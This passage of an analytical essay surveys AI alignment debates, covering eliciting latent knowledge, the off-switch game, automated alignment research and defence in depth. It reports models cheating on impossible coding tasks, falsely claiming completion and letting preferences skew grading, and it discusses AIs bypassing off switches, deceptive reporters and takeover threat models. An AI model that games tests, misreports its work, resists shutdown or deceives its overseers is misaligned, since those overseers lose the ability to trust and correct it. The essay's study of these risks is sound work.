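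Some proposals pass. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, suspects that concepts have a common format that reflects objective facts about the world, so that people could learn to recognise the concepts in an alien mind. Soares thinks this would solve a big part of the problem if it were true. He doesn't think it is true in the way Wentworth needs, but the proposal still passes because the test concerns what a project is trying to do, not how likely it is to work.

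The test is therefore a poor guide to whether a proposal is adequate, and Soares mostly uses it to judge whether the field is working on the right things. He says alignment is a problem of normal difficulty that very few people are trying to solve, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed". If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated projects like Wentworth's, he would start to think the odds might be favourable.

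The test also assumes a sharp left turn, so someone who expects AI to improve gradually could reasonably prefer Drexler's services to Wentworth's theory, because avoiding a problem is often easier than solving it. Soares warns that he was mostly arguing with imaginary versions of these researchers and had probably misunderstood some of them.

### Is the test too vague to pass?

Soares also criticised Christiano's own research on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means training a second system, called a reporter, to reveal what an AI knows, including whether it is considering deception. Soares objected that an AI might gain new abilities by means other than training, much as humans got most of their technology from culture rather than genes. The AI's concepts might then change too fast for the reporter to follow.

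Christiano answered that this objection was too vague to be useful. His team writes down specific ways an AI might become more capable outside training, such as making longer chains of logical deductions or learning by trial and error in a new environment, and then asks whether the reporter would still work in each case. He had found real problems this way, but none that looked fatal. He wanted Soares either to describe an AI whose thinking would defeat the method or to explain why cases that nobody can describe should be so much worse than the ones people can describe.

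Wentworth replied that describing the problem precisely may be the hardest part of solving it, so researchers who work only on what they can already describe may never reach the rest. Christiano said he was asking for examples, which is less demanding than asking for a formal definition, and compared his approach with cryptography. Protecting messages against one known kind of interception doesn't make the internet secure, he argued, but it would be strange to dismiss that work on the grounds that the real danger is attacks nobody has imagined.

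Christiano has the stronger argument about the test. A danger can be real even if nobody can describe it well, but researchers can't do much with a test that doesn't let them tell when a proposal has passed. Wentworth's example shows that proposals can pass, but at present the only reliable way to find out whether one does is to ask Soares.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in their 2025 book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question that matters is whether they are right that everyone would die if the AI companies succeeded. Several of the book's critics think the danger is serious but object to how certain Yudkowsky and Soares are.

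In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no current plan for safe AI will work, because humanity gets only one shot at the real test. They tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI whose developers keep it under control with "clever tricks" until it begins to think in a new way and the tricks stop working. They support the story with failures of real models. For example, companies had trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this training more easily by asking in Portuguese.

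Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), argues that the "one shot" claim assumes the AI that matters will be radically unlike all earlier ones, and that the book barely defends this assumption. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, she thinks people will get more than one shot. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AIs to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent plenty of time there. She also objects that the book treats the failures of present models as a warning about superintelligence but says little about the failures that developers have fixed. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in 2023 for its jealous outbursts, and such open hostility has since become very rare.

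In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Max Harms disputes Collier's claim about having more than one chance. He says a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails might teach people something, but wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier later conceded that she had overstated how extreme an intelligence explosion the book requires. She still thought it needed a sharp break with earlier systems, and she denied that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. For instance, an AI might need slow biological experiments to carry out its plan, which would give people time to respond.

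Harms is right that some AI will be the first one able to win, however gradually people get there. But that doesn't mean people will be unprepared. Developers will know a good deal about that AI if it is only slightly stronger than one they have already caught misbehaving, but they may know almost nothing about it if it is far stronger. Gradual progress doesn't remove the first critical try, but it could greatly improve the chance of succeeding at it.

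In his review, the philosopher William MacAskill objected more broadly that the book's proposed ban is extremely unlikely to happen and distracts from more practical measures. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he defended the view that the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%. On this view, the right response is to try "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow AI development at the most dangerous stage.

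Defenders of the book say that it calls today's safety research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill replied that this makes the book's confidence harder to understand, because future researchers will have help from more capable AIs and other measures may buy them extra time. He asked how anyone can be sure that these together will make no real difference without a worldwide halt. One commenter asked in return how anyone can be sure that they will be enough to make a halt unnecessary. Nobody can be sure of either, which is a problem for the book because its title expresses certainty.

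Bensinger's own argument shows how much the two claims differ. He wrote that people can hardly be more than 90% confident in everything that would have to go right in a race to superintelligence, so the race carries at least a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book hadn't argued for a 10% chance of ruin. Bensinger later told Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, that he cared much more about agreement on the need for government involvement and a possible slowdown than about whether the risk was 20–50% or something worse.

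That seems a sensible priority, and many of the critics could accept it. Collier says she would have agreed with a book that claimed the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whose response appears in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found the book's claims overconfident but called the book "a much-needed missing piece".

### What newer models add

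Newer models have provided evidence for both sides. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must come to want things. When the newsletter republished the review, it added a recent result that counts against its own objection. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. They gave good grades about 74% of the time when warned that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3% of the time when told that a good grade would.

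So large a difference is hard to explain unless the models, in some sense, preferred that nobody be punished. They let this preference interfere with the job they had been given, which is the kind of behaviour that worries Yudkowsky. But reluctance to punish people is hardly an alien goal, and it fits Collier's suggestion that models trained on human writing may pick up human values along with human knowledge. Anthropic also found the behaviour in a harmless exercise, as Christiano would hope, although this doesn't show that a more capable model would reveal its preferences so readily.

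Some people who build AI systems object to the pessimists more generally, saying that tidy theories about how AIs will behave have repeatedly turned out to be wrong, and that people who don't work with these systems every day underestimate how often this happens. If so, that is an equally good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's predictions and a developer's prediction that a new system will be safe.

### How much pessimism does the case support?

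Two of the four premises support less than they seem to, because neither establishes how likely the attempt is to fail. The finality of the first critical try explains why failure would be so bad, but a surgeon also gets only one chance at some operations and usually succeeds. Competition explains why people may have to act before they are ready. Yudkowsky's conclusion that death is nearly certain also depends on good behaviour breaking down as AIs become more capable, and on the breakdown staying hidden until it is too late.

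Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the weaker claim that good behaviour has to carry over to more dangerous systems and that nobody has shown it will. The stronger claim, that it almost certainly won't, depends on an analogy with evolution, a failed search for a formula and some plausible reasoning about goals. Those are reasons to worry, but they aren't nearly enough to justify 95% confidence about machines nobody has built. Lawfare likewise calls the book's thesis unproven, because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI arrives.

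Yudkowsky makes a good argument that uncertainty should not be comforting. If engineers overlook something important about a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than expected. Surprises tend to be bad when only a few outcomes are good. How far this applies to AI depends on how much room for error there is, and a corrigible AI may leave more room than one that needs perfect values. Engineers can also test a rocket's parts before anyone boards it. But the comparison still shows that ignorance is not a reason to expect success.

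The evidence therefore justifies serious doubt. No present proposal is a proven way to make superintelligence safe, but the evidence doesn't show that they are all hopeless. Yudkowsky's own bar is so low that he can reject nearly every proposal only by relying on the premises he states most confidently, which are also his least secure.

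## Should a research idea face the same test as a plan to release a system?

A critic who calls an idea inadequate may mean that nobody should release a superintelligence that relies on it, or that nobody should spend a month thinking about it. The same evidence can justify the first verdict but not the second, because releasing an unsafe superintelligence would do far more harm than wasting a month on a bad idea.

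| Decision | If people wrongly say yes | If people wrongly say no |
|---|---|---|
| Study the idea | A researcher loses some months | A good idea may wait years for someone else to try it |
| Fund it | Better projects go without money and people | A promising approach stalls |
| Train a system with it | The developer wastes money, or creates something dangerous if the system is capable enough | Nobody learns whether the idea works in practice |
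| Release the system | The public suffers harm, perhaps irreversibly | People lose the benefits, and a less careful rival may get ahead |
| Hand over lasting power | People may never get control back | People keep doing work that AIs would do better, perhaps including safety work |

If missing a good idea would be fifty times as bad as wasting a few months on a bad one, any idea with more than about a 2% chance of working is worth studying. If releasing a dangerous system would be fifty times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should be at least about 98% sure the system is safe before releasing it. Fifty is an invented figure, and far too low where the harm could be extinction, but even at fifty the two thresholds are very far apart.

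Rejecting a plan has drawbacks even when the decision is about lasting power. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors and also make the strategic decisions. It predicts that refusing to defer will become less and less competitive, and that controlling AIs will become infeasible once they are capable enough. It recommends deferring only to AIs slightly more capable than the job requires.

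### Could a later version work?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often objects to one way of carrying out a project and then becomes pessimistic about the whole project. Someone who says an idea can work is claiming only that some version of it works, and future researchers get to choose the version. To refute the idea, a critic therefore needs an objection that no later version could overcome. One of Christiano's examples is using interpretability tools in training. If developers train an AI until their tools find no bad thoughts in it, the AI may have learned to hide them. But later researchers could use the tools only for checking, and never train on the results.

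Christiano wants critics to engage with the strongest existing versions of an idea, not every possible version, and then ask whether people could overcome the objection as they learn more. He also thinks Yudkowsky is inconsistent in readily assuming that future AIs will find some way to cause trouble while giving much less credit to the future humans trying to stop them.

A sceptic can answer that, with this allowance, no idea could ever be rejected. The inventor of a failed perpetual motion machine can always promise a better design. Physicists can dismiss that promise only because they have a law that covers every design, and nobody has a comparable law about alignment.

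Yudkowsky grants that a good version of an idea might exist. In an exchange with Russell published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he says a textbook from the future might contain a simple training method that makes an AI home in on what people really want. But he expects every method anyone can state today to be either deadly or too vague to mean anything. The two sides disagree more about whether anyone will find a working version in time than about whether one exists.

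Failed attempts should affect that judgement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable version exists and, if it does, each serious attempt has a 20% chance of finding it. After five failures, the chance that it exists drops to about 25%, and after ten, to about 10%. No single failure refutes the idea, but its defenders can't keep promising a better version with the same confidence. At 10%, the idea may still deserve a researcher's time, but those odds are far too low to justify releasing a superintelligence.

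### Would an uncertain AI let people switch it off?

People often disagree about whether a proposal has failed. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues suggested that an AI would accept shutdown if it were unsure what people wanted. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off.

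Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, a rational human will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

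They also point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool, because the car has better information than the toddler about what it should do. In the example above, the robot does better by waiting as long as the human makes the wrong choice less than 40% of the time. If the robot were 99% sure that its plan was good, the human would have to be wrong less than 1% of the time. An AI therefore has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident.

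MIRI's objection, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that the robot could instead avoid shutdown, learn all it can about what people want, and then act without asking. It would carry out a good plan and replace a bad one with something people liked better. In the example, this could be worth as much as 10, compared with 6 for waiting. A robot that expects to stop deferring later also has a reason to resist shutdown now. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the original paper had already mentioned that a robot might disable the switch and learn more before deciding.

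This would be fine if the robot ended up with the right idea of what people want. But people are often mistaken or inconsistent about what they want, so the robot's designers have to give it rules for interpreting human behaviour. If those rules are wrong, the robot can learn everything it can and still reach the wrong answer. It will then resist correction, much as a robot with a fixed goal would.

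Russell replied that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. If its goal were only slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they could alone. Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain to stop asking people what they want. It will stop once it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it, and he thinks its best guess at that point will be far from what people value. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

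Russell and Yudkowsky also seem to have been judging the proposal by different standards. Russell compared it to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a huge number, which is obviously progress. Yudkowsky agreed that teaching an AI how to learn human values was progress towards a sovereign, but objected that it did nothing to make the AI accept shutdown. So even if neither of them disputes the theorem, Yudkowsky can think he has refuted the proposal while Russell thinks Yudkowsky has missed the point.

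Later research hasn't settled the matter. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-authored, examines cases where the AI knows things the human doesn't. In one example, a human wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the AI knows which version its code will work on. The best policy in which the AI always asks permission is worth 1 on average. If the AI runs code for the older version without asking, and asks only about code for the newer one, the average rises to 1.75. An AI that cares only about helping a perfectly rational human will therefore sometimes bypass the off switch. Telling the human more can even make the AI defer less. The human is better off in this game, so the AI isn't rebelling, but the 2016 guarantee still fails when the AI has private information.

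Other results are more favorable to the original idea. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty may not be enough. In 2022, MIRI could also object that nobody knew how to make a modern AI learn human goals in this way. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that has since helped effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Christiano could fairly cite this as a later version of the idea that meets an earlier objection. It probably wouldn't impress Yudkowsky, who had already accepted that developers could train AIs to pursue simple goals in well-defined artificial worlds.

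Some researchers still aim to build an AI that accepts shutdown, but no longer rely on uncertainty to achieve it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to guarantee corrigibility in an adapted version of Garber's game by giving the AI a small set of carefully chosen goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an AI that has no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time. If one of these approaches worked, it would show that an AI can be built to accept shutdown, but not that uncertainty is the way to do it. Defenders of an idea can count a successor's success in its favor if they are vague enough about what the idea was.

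MIRI's objection is a good reason not to release a superintelligence whose only safeguard is uncertainty about human preferences, but a poor reason to stop studying the subject. Arbital still suggests further research, even though it says that critics had immediately shot down every formal rule for learning human values proposed by 2017. One suggestion is to look for an AI that expects its own reasoning about human values to go wrong however much it learns.

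### Can AIs do the research?

Both Christiano and Carlsmith hope that AIs will do much of the work on alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan in which each generation of AIs helps people study the next. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next generation isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new AIs, and they help assess their successors.

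Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry that AIs doing this research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment even if they had no hidden plans. If the developer believed it and released a misaligned AI, people might not get a chance to correct the mistake. The researchers set aside the risk of the AIs sabotaging the work. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next generation, because in that case developers would at least know they had failed.

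Christiano's point that checking is easier than producing doesn't remove this worry, because alignment research involves judgements that nobody can easily check, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. In the off-switch dispute, for example, anyone with some mathematics can check the 2016 theorem, but experts still disagree about what it means for a real AI, even though people wrote that proposal without help from AIs.

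Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be harder to check than human research. Developers train AIs to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. AIs also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. They already misreport difficult work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

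Even if each study is sound, people may combine the results badly. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a scheming AI. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in a thousand. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption and would all miss the AI if that assumption were false. If the assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten miss the AI is at least 10%. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share such assumptions.

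AIs have done very well where researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten problems in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The AIs proposed training methods, tested them and built on each other's results. Their leading method for each problem also improved scores on a test the AIs had never seen. The researchers then asked 28 people with AI safety experience for ideas on seven of the problems. The AIs beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

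The comparison somewhat favors the AIs, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AIs' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly an AI resubmitting the same method in case it scored higher by chance. But in another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

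These results are strong evidence that AIs can contribute to alignment research, and they support Christiano's claim about checking where a good test exists. The results don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with existing tests. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their AIs would have nothing to optimise if asked to fix a failure that nobody has learned to measure. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

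The plan therefore easily deserves study and funding. A developer who wants to release a system because AIs have assessed it as safe should have to meet a much higher standard. The developer should also have to show how people checked the AIs' judgements where no test exists. Success on measurable problems isn't enough, since the worst failures may be ones that nobody knows how to measure.

### How harsh should critics be?

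Harsh criticism can make people give up on a good idea, or on alignment altogether. It is hard to know how often this happens, because people who leave a field rarely publish their reasons. The loss could be serious in a field with so few researchers, especially if newcomers conclude that the experts will dismiss whatever they propose.

But gentle criticism can do harm too, if it lets people carry on with projects that avoid Soares's "hard bits". Such projects use up money and talent, and can make a developer look better prepared than it is. A hundred papers on problems that are easy to measure may reassure a company's board without providing any evidence about whether a superintelligence would accept shutdown.

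Critics can avoid much of the discouragement by being specific. The objection about fully updated deference was severe, but it described exactly what the AI would do and what a better proposal would have to prevent. Researchers can work with that kind of detail, but not with "this is hopeless." Critics should also say whether they object to studying an idea or to releasing a system based on it. An idea's inventor can reasonably ask for patience while studying it, but not while using it to justify a release.

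Cheap AI labour strengthens the case for trying more ideas. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their automated researchers at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid people. At that price, it makes little sense to argue for months about an idea that an AI could test within a day. People still have to judge the ideas that can't be tested, and they may soon have far more of them.

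## Must a proposal survive the worst case, or can several imperfect measures be enough?

People can look for ways an idea might fail even when nobody can test it. Under a *worst-case standard*, a proposal fails if anyone can describe a plausible way to defeat it, however unlikely. Christiano sets himself this standard in *My research methodology*. Most ways of preventing an AI from deceiving people depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He wants a method that works however those facts turn out, and admits this is a much higher bar.

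Most developers rely on several imperfect safeguards and hope they won't all fail at once. Whether that is enough depends partly on the reasons for assuming the worst case.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

The worst-case standard comes from computer security. A program with one exploitable flaw in a million lines of code is insecure, because attackers will look for the flaw. Yudkowsky has long urged alignment researchers to adopt this "security mindset". Shlegeris says in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them.

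The reason for requiring a proposal to survive the worst case that is closest to computer security is that an opponent is looking for flaws. Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. Even if only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, the AI may find one by searching for those the checkers will miss. This reason doesn't apply if nothing is searching for the flaw, or if the flaw is too hard for the opponent to find.

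Sometimes there is no opponent, but most of the possible results are bad. Some researchers expect training to produce deceptive AIs because there are more ways for an AI to do well in training by being deceptive than by being aligned. But nobody is steering training toward a deceptive AI, so if half of the AIs it might produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50%. The argument therefore has to show how common bad results are, not just that they are possible. Shlegeris says he confused these two reasons himself until shortly before he wrote the post.

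Another reason to assume the worst case is that a method that survives it will also work in every easier case. Cryptographers designing a way to send private messages assume that an eavesdropper reads everything, although usually nobody is listening. Alignment researchers do something similar when they look for methods that don't need interpretability tools. They expect to have some, but want an alternative in case those aren't good enough. This approach stops being useful if the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible.

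A researcher might also study bad scenarios because work on them makes the most difference. A project that doubles the odds of success raises its probability from 50% to 67%, but only from 1% to about 2%, or from 99% to 99.5%. Someone who thinks things will probably go well should therefore work on scenarios that look unusually bad to them, where success is closer to 50% likely. By the same reasoning, someone who expects failure should work on scenarios that look unusually good.

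Some dangers are individually far-fetched but numerous. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons the data. He thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible as this one. If each had a one in a thousand chance, there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one happened. That is a good reason to have somebody work through the list, but doing so matters much less if other safeguards would catch most of these problems.

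Lastly, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. This justifies adding some pessimism to an estimate, but not assuming the worst. Someone who has already corrected for this optimism shouldn't do it again.

Mary Phuong, another researcher, suggested to Shlegeris that some of these are reasons to believe things will go badly, while others are only reasons to work on the cases where they do. A cryptographer, for example, can plan for an eavesdropper without believing there is one. But a critic who uses an unlikely scenario to argue against releasing a system has to show either that the scenario is more likely than it seems or that something will seek it out.

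### The diamond and the camera

Christiano's best-known use of the worst-case standard is the research on eliciting latent knowledge that Soares criticised. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes their approach at the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses a series whose predicted video people like. Some of these videos will show a diamond only because the AI has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. People can't tell this from the video, but the AI's prediction model must in some sense contain the information, or it couldn't have predicted the video correctly. The researchers want to train a reporter that answers honestly when people ask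 whether the diamond is still there.

They look for a training method by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a case where it might fail. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the same training could produce. The builder can reply that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If that reply fails, the builder needs a new method.

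In the first round, the builder proposes to train the reporter on easy cases, where people know what happened, and hopes it will stay honest in hard ones. The breaker answers that the reporter might learn to report what a person watching the video would believe happened. An honest reporter and this dishonest one would both get perfect scores in training. But if the AI later fooled the person watching, the dishonest reporter would repeat that person's mistake.

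The builder then suggests having a person operate the building and try to trick the others, so that the correct answers come from someone who knows the trick. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to check for every trick a human might think of and still miss one that relied on physics no human understands.

So the builder brings in other AIs to teach people more science. The breaker points out that training a neural network may discover things much more efficiently than any process people can follow. In that case, the helpers would know less than the AI they were meant to expose, unless developers spent far more on them. Finally, the builder proposes searching directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker replies that the best picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

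None of the breaker's cases has to be likely. The AI in the game reasons with a tidy network of probabilities. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real one would be much messier, but they argue that a good method shouldn't fail just because an AI happens to think in this simple way. To win, the breaker still needs a case where the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a plain question that it understands, even though the AI knows the right one. ARC applied the same standard when it offered prizes for new ideas. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, each entry had to deal with every counterexample that ARC had already posted.

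### Should a release have to win the same game?

The game suits research because losing a round does little harm and shows what the next method has to do. Researchers can also play it without waiting for experiments, or for AIs that don't exist yet. Christiano and colleagues were afraid that a method that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards and leave no time to find another.

The game is in one way too easy a test for deciding whether to release a system. A method might survive only because the breakers lacked imagination, and Christiano and colleagues say that a method that works on paper is only ready for people to start testing it.

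In another way, the worst-case test is too hard, because a method can fail it over a scenario that would almost never happen. In the first round, Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the honest reporter or the dishonest one, and that this is enough to worry them.

They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Recent work has mostly shown why it is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct. For example, an AI that an engineer trains to spot errors in code might instead learn to predict what the engineer would say. Its behaviour would look the same until it met errors too subtle for the engineer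 to notice.

The theorem shows that training may produce the wrong AI, but not how often. It covers only methods that treat equally capable AIs alike, so a method that looked inside AIs and favoured honest ones could fall outside it. Friedl and colleagues have a more worrying result for cases where the person giving feedback makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. In those cases, every AI that does perfectly in training is dishonest, because an honest one would lose marks whenever the person was wrong. Real people often make such mistakes, so their feedback pushes AIs towards dishonesty, though the result doesn't prove that all real AIs will be dishonest, because they don't do perfectly in training.

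Shlegeris's first two reasons both matter for a decision about release, but at different points. Training doesn't optimize for a dishonest reporter, so before training the developer should ask how likely one is. But if training does produce one, the AI guarding the diamond will be searching for plans that look good to people, and some of the best-looking plans will be ones that the reporter fails to expose. The AI is then in effect an opponent, and it may well find any hole that somebody can describe.

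It would therefore be too demanding to reject a system because someone can imagine its training going wrong. But the safeguards meant to hold if training does go wrong can reasonably be held to a worst-case standard, provided the AI is capable enough to find their weaknesses.

### What if the problem is easier than that?

The worst case may never arise. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested thinking of alignment as a problem that might be anything from very easy to impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this range into a scale, where each level describes what would suffice to align an AI powerful enough to transform the world.

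| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the AI a clearly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Feedback from AIs as well, guided by written principles |
| 4 | Methods that help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | The same, with AIs researching better supervision |
| 6 | Supervision that also looks inside the AI for signs of deception |
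| 7 | Experiments on dangerous AIs that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory that predicts how AIs will behave before anyone builds them |
| 9 | A new kind of AI that doesn't use deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

The scale's author sees big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8, where Soares's sharp left turn becomes relevant. When GPT-4 was a leading model, the author placed the methods developers were using between levels 2 and 3, and thought this was plausibly about what GPT-4 needed. A stronger model might need methods from a higher level, so developers have to keep their methods ahead of the level their newest model requires.

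People can also mean different things by "enough". Christiano wants a method that works on an AI of any strength. Carlsmith wants only to reach the point where safe AIs can help with the rest. Someone with that goal can accept a method that will eventually fail, as long as people don't use it beyond its limits.

Nobody knows the level, and a measure that is adequate at one level can be harmful at another. Human feedback would solve the problem at level 2, but at level 6 it would make a deceptive AI look friendly and sell better. This is why, as the scale's author puts it, "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities."

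In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano says that his research is about cases where almost everything goes wrong, though he doesn't expect the worst case and thinks much of humanity's chance of survival comes from easier ones. He still warns against picking one convenient possibility and planning for it, because even if alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy in a way nobody predicted.

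Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about how AI companies might avoid a catastrophe, thinks there is more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. In the optimistic scenario he describes, the first AIs of roughly human ability might be fairly easy to align. They would have learned from human writing what it means to do what a supervisor wants, and might find it hard to fool the supervisor if anybody was checking. Developers could add ordinary precautions, such as training some AIs to point out dangers in others and having people check a random sample of the warnings.

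If that worked, safe AIs might greatly outnumber dangerous ones. They could look for an easy way to align their successors, help demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments enforced safety standards, or fix so many security holes that people could contain very capable AIs. Karnofsky expects all this to look messy up close, as most successful human projects do, but measures with large gaps can still prevent a disaster.

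He considers three main objections: that AIs may go far beyond human ability before anyone has safe human-level ones, that even human-level AIs may have ambitious goals of their own, and that a few dangerous AIs may be able to defeat many safe ones. He finds each plausible but less than 50% likely. Even so, at least one could be likely to be right. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 78%.

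Karnofsky can accept that figure, because he claims only that success is possible without a miracle, and he says he doesn't want anyone to relax. His account is a good answer to people who think failure is certain. But if any one of the objections would be fatal, a 22% chance of success wouldn't meet even Yudkowsky's minimum.

Karnofsky hoped for some luck, and took some comfort from how little reinforcement learning the leading models had gone through. They have since gone through more, as he guessed they would.

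### Several safeguards and one shared cause

*Defence in depth* means relying on several imperfect safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Safety engineers often picture the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Nuclear plants, for example, have monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in planning against misuse.

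Combining several imperfect safeguards can greatly reduce risk. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But safeguards can share a weakness, and if these ten always failed together, the risk would still be 10%.

Reality is likely to be somewhere in between. Take three safeguards that each fail 30% of the time. If they are independent, all three fail 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose their reliability depends on how hard alignment is. In a quarter of possible worlds it is hard, and each safeguard fails 90% of the time. In the rest it is easy, and each fails 10% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 30% of the time on average, but the chance that all three fail is

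0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 18%.

That is nearly seven times the risk, and measuring each safeguard's average reliability would not reveal the difference. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason.

The later safeguards are least reliable when the earlier ones have failed, which is when people need them, because a failure means people are probably in the hard world. The first safeguard has a 30% chance of failing. If it fails, the second has a 70% chance of failing, and if both fail, the third has an 87% chance of failing.

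Adding more safeguards of the same kind lowers the risk slowly. It would take about 21 such safeguards to get it down to 2.7%. Replacing one of the original three with a safeguard that also fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the risk from 18% to 6.3%. Even if the replacement failed half the time, the risk would fall to 10.5%. A less reliable safeguard can therefore be a better addition than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons.

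Almost all of the 18% comes from the hard world, which is a good argument for the kind of research Christiano does. A method that worked in the worst case could be one of several safeguards, and it would be the most likely to work if the others failed.

### A 2.6% chance of extinction

The same issue arises when people estimate the risk from AI in stages. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five things that could each prevent a catastrophe and estimated the chance that each would fail, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

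| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training turns out to be enough | 30% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 30% |
| An AI misbehaves alarmingly and people shut the technology down | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 80% |

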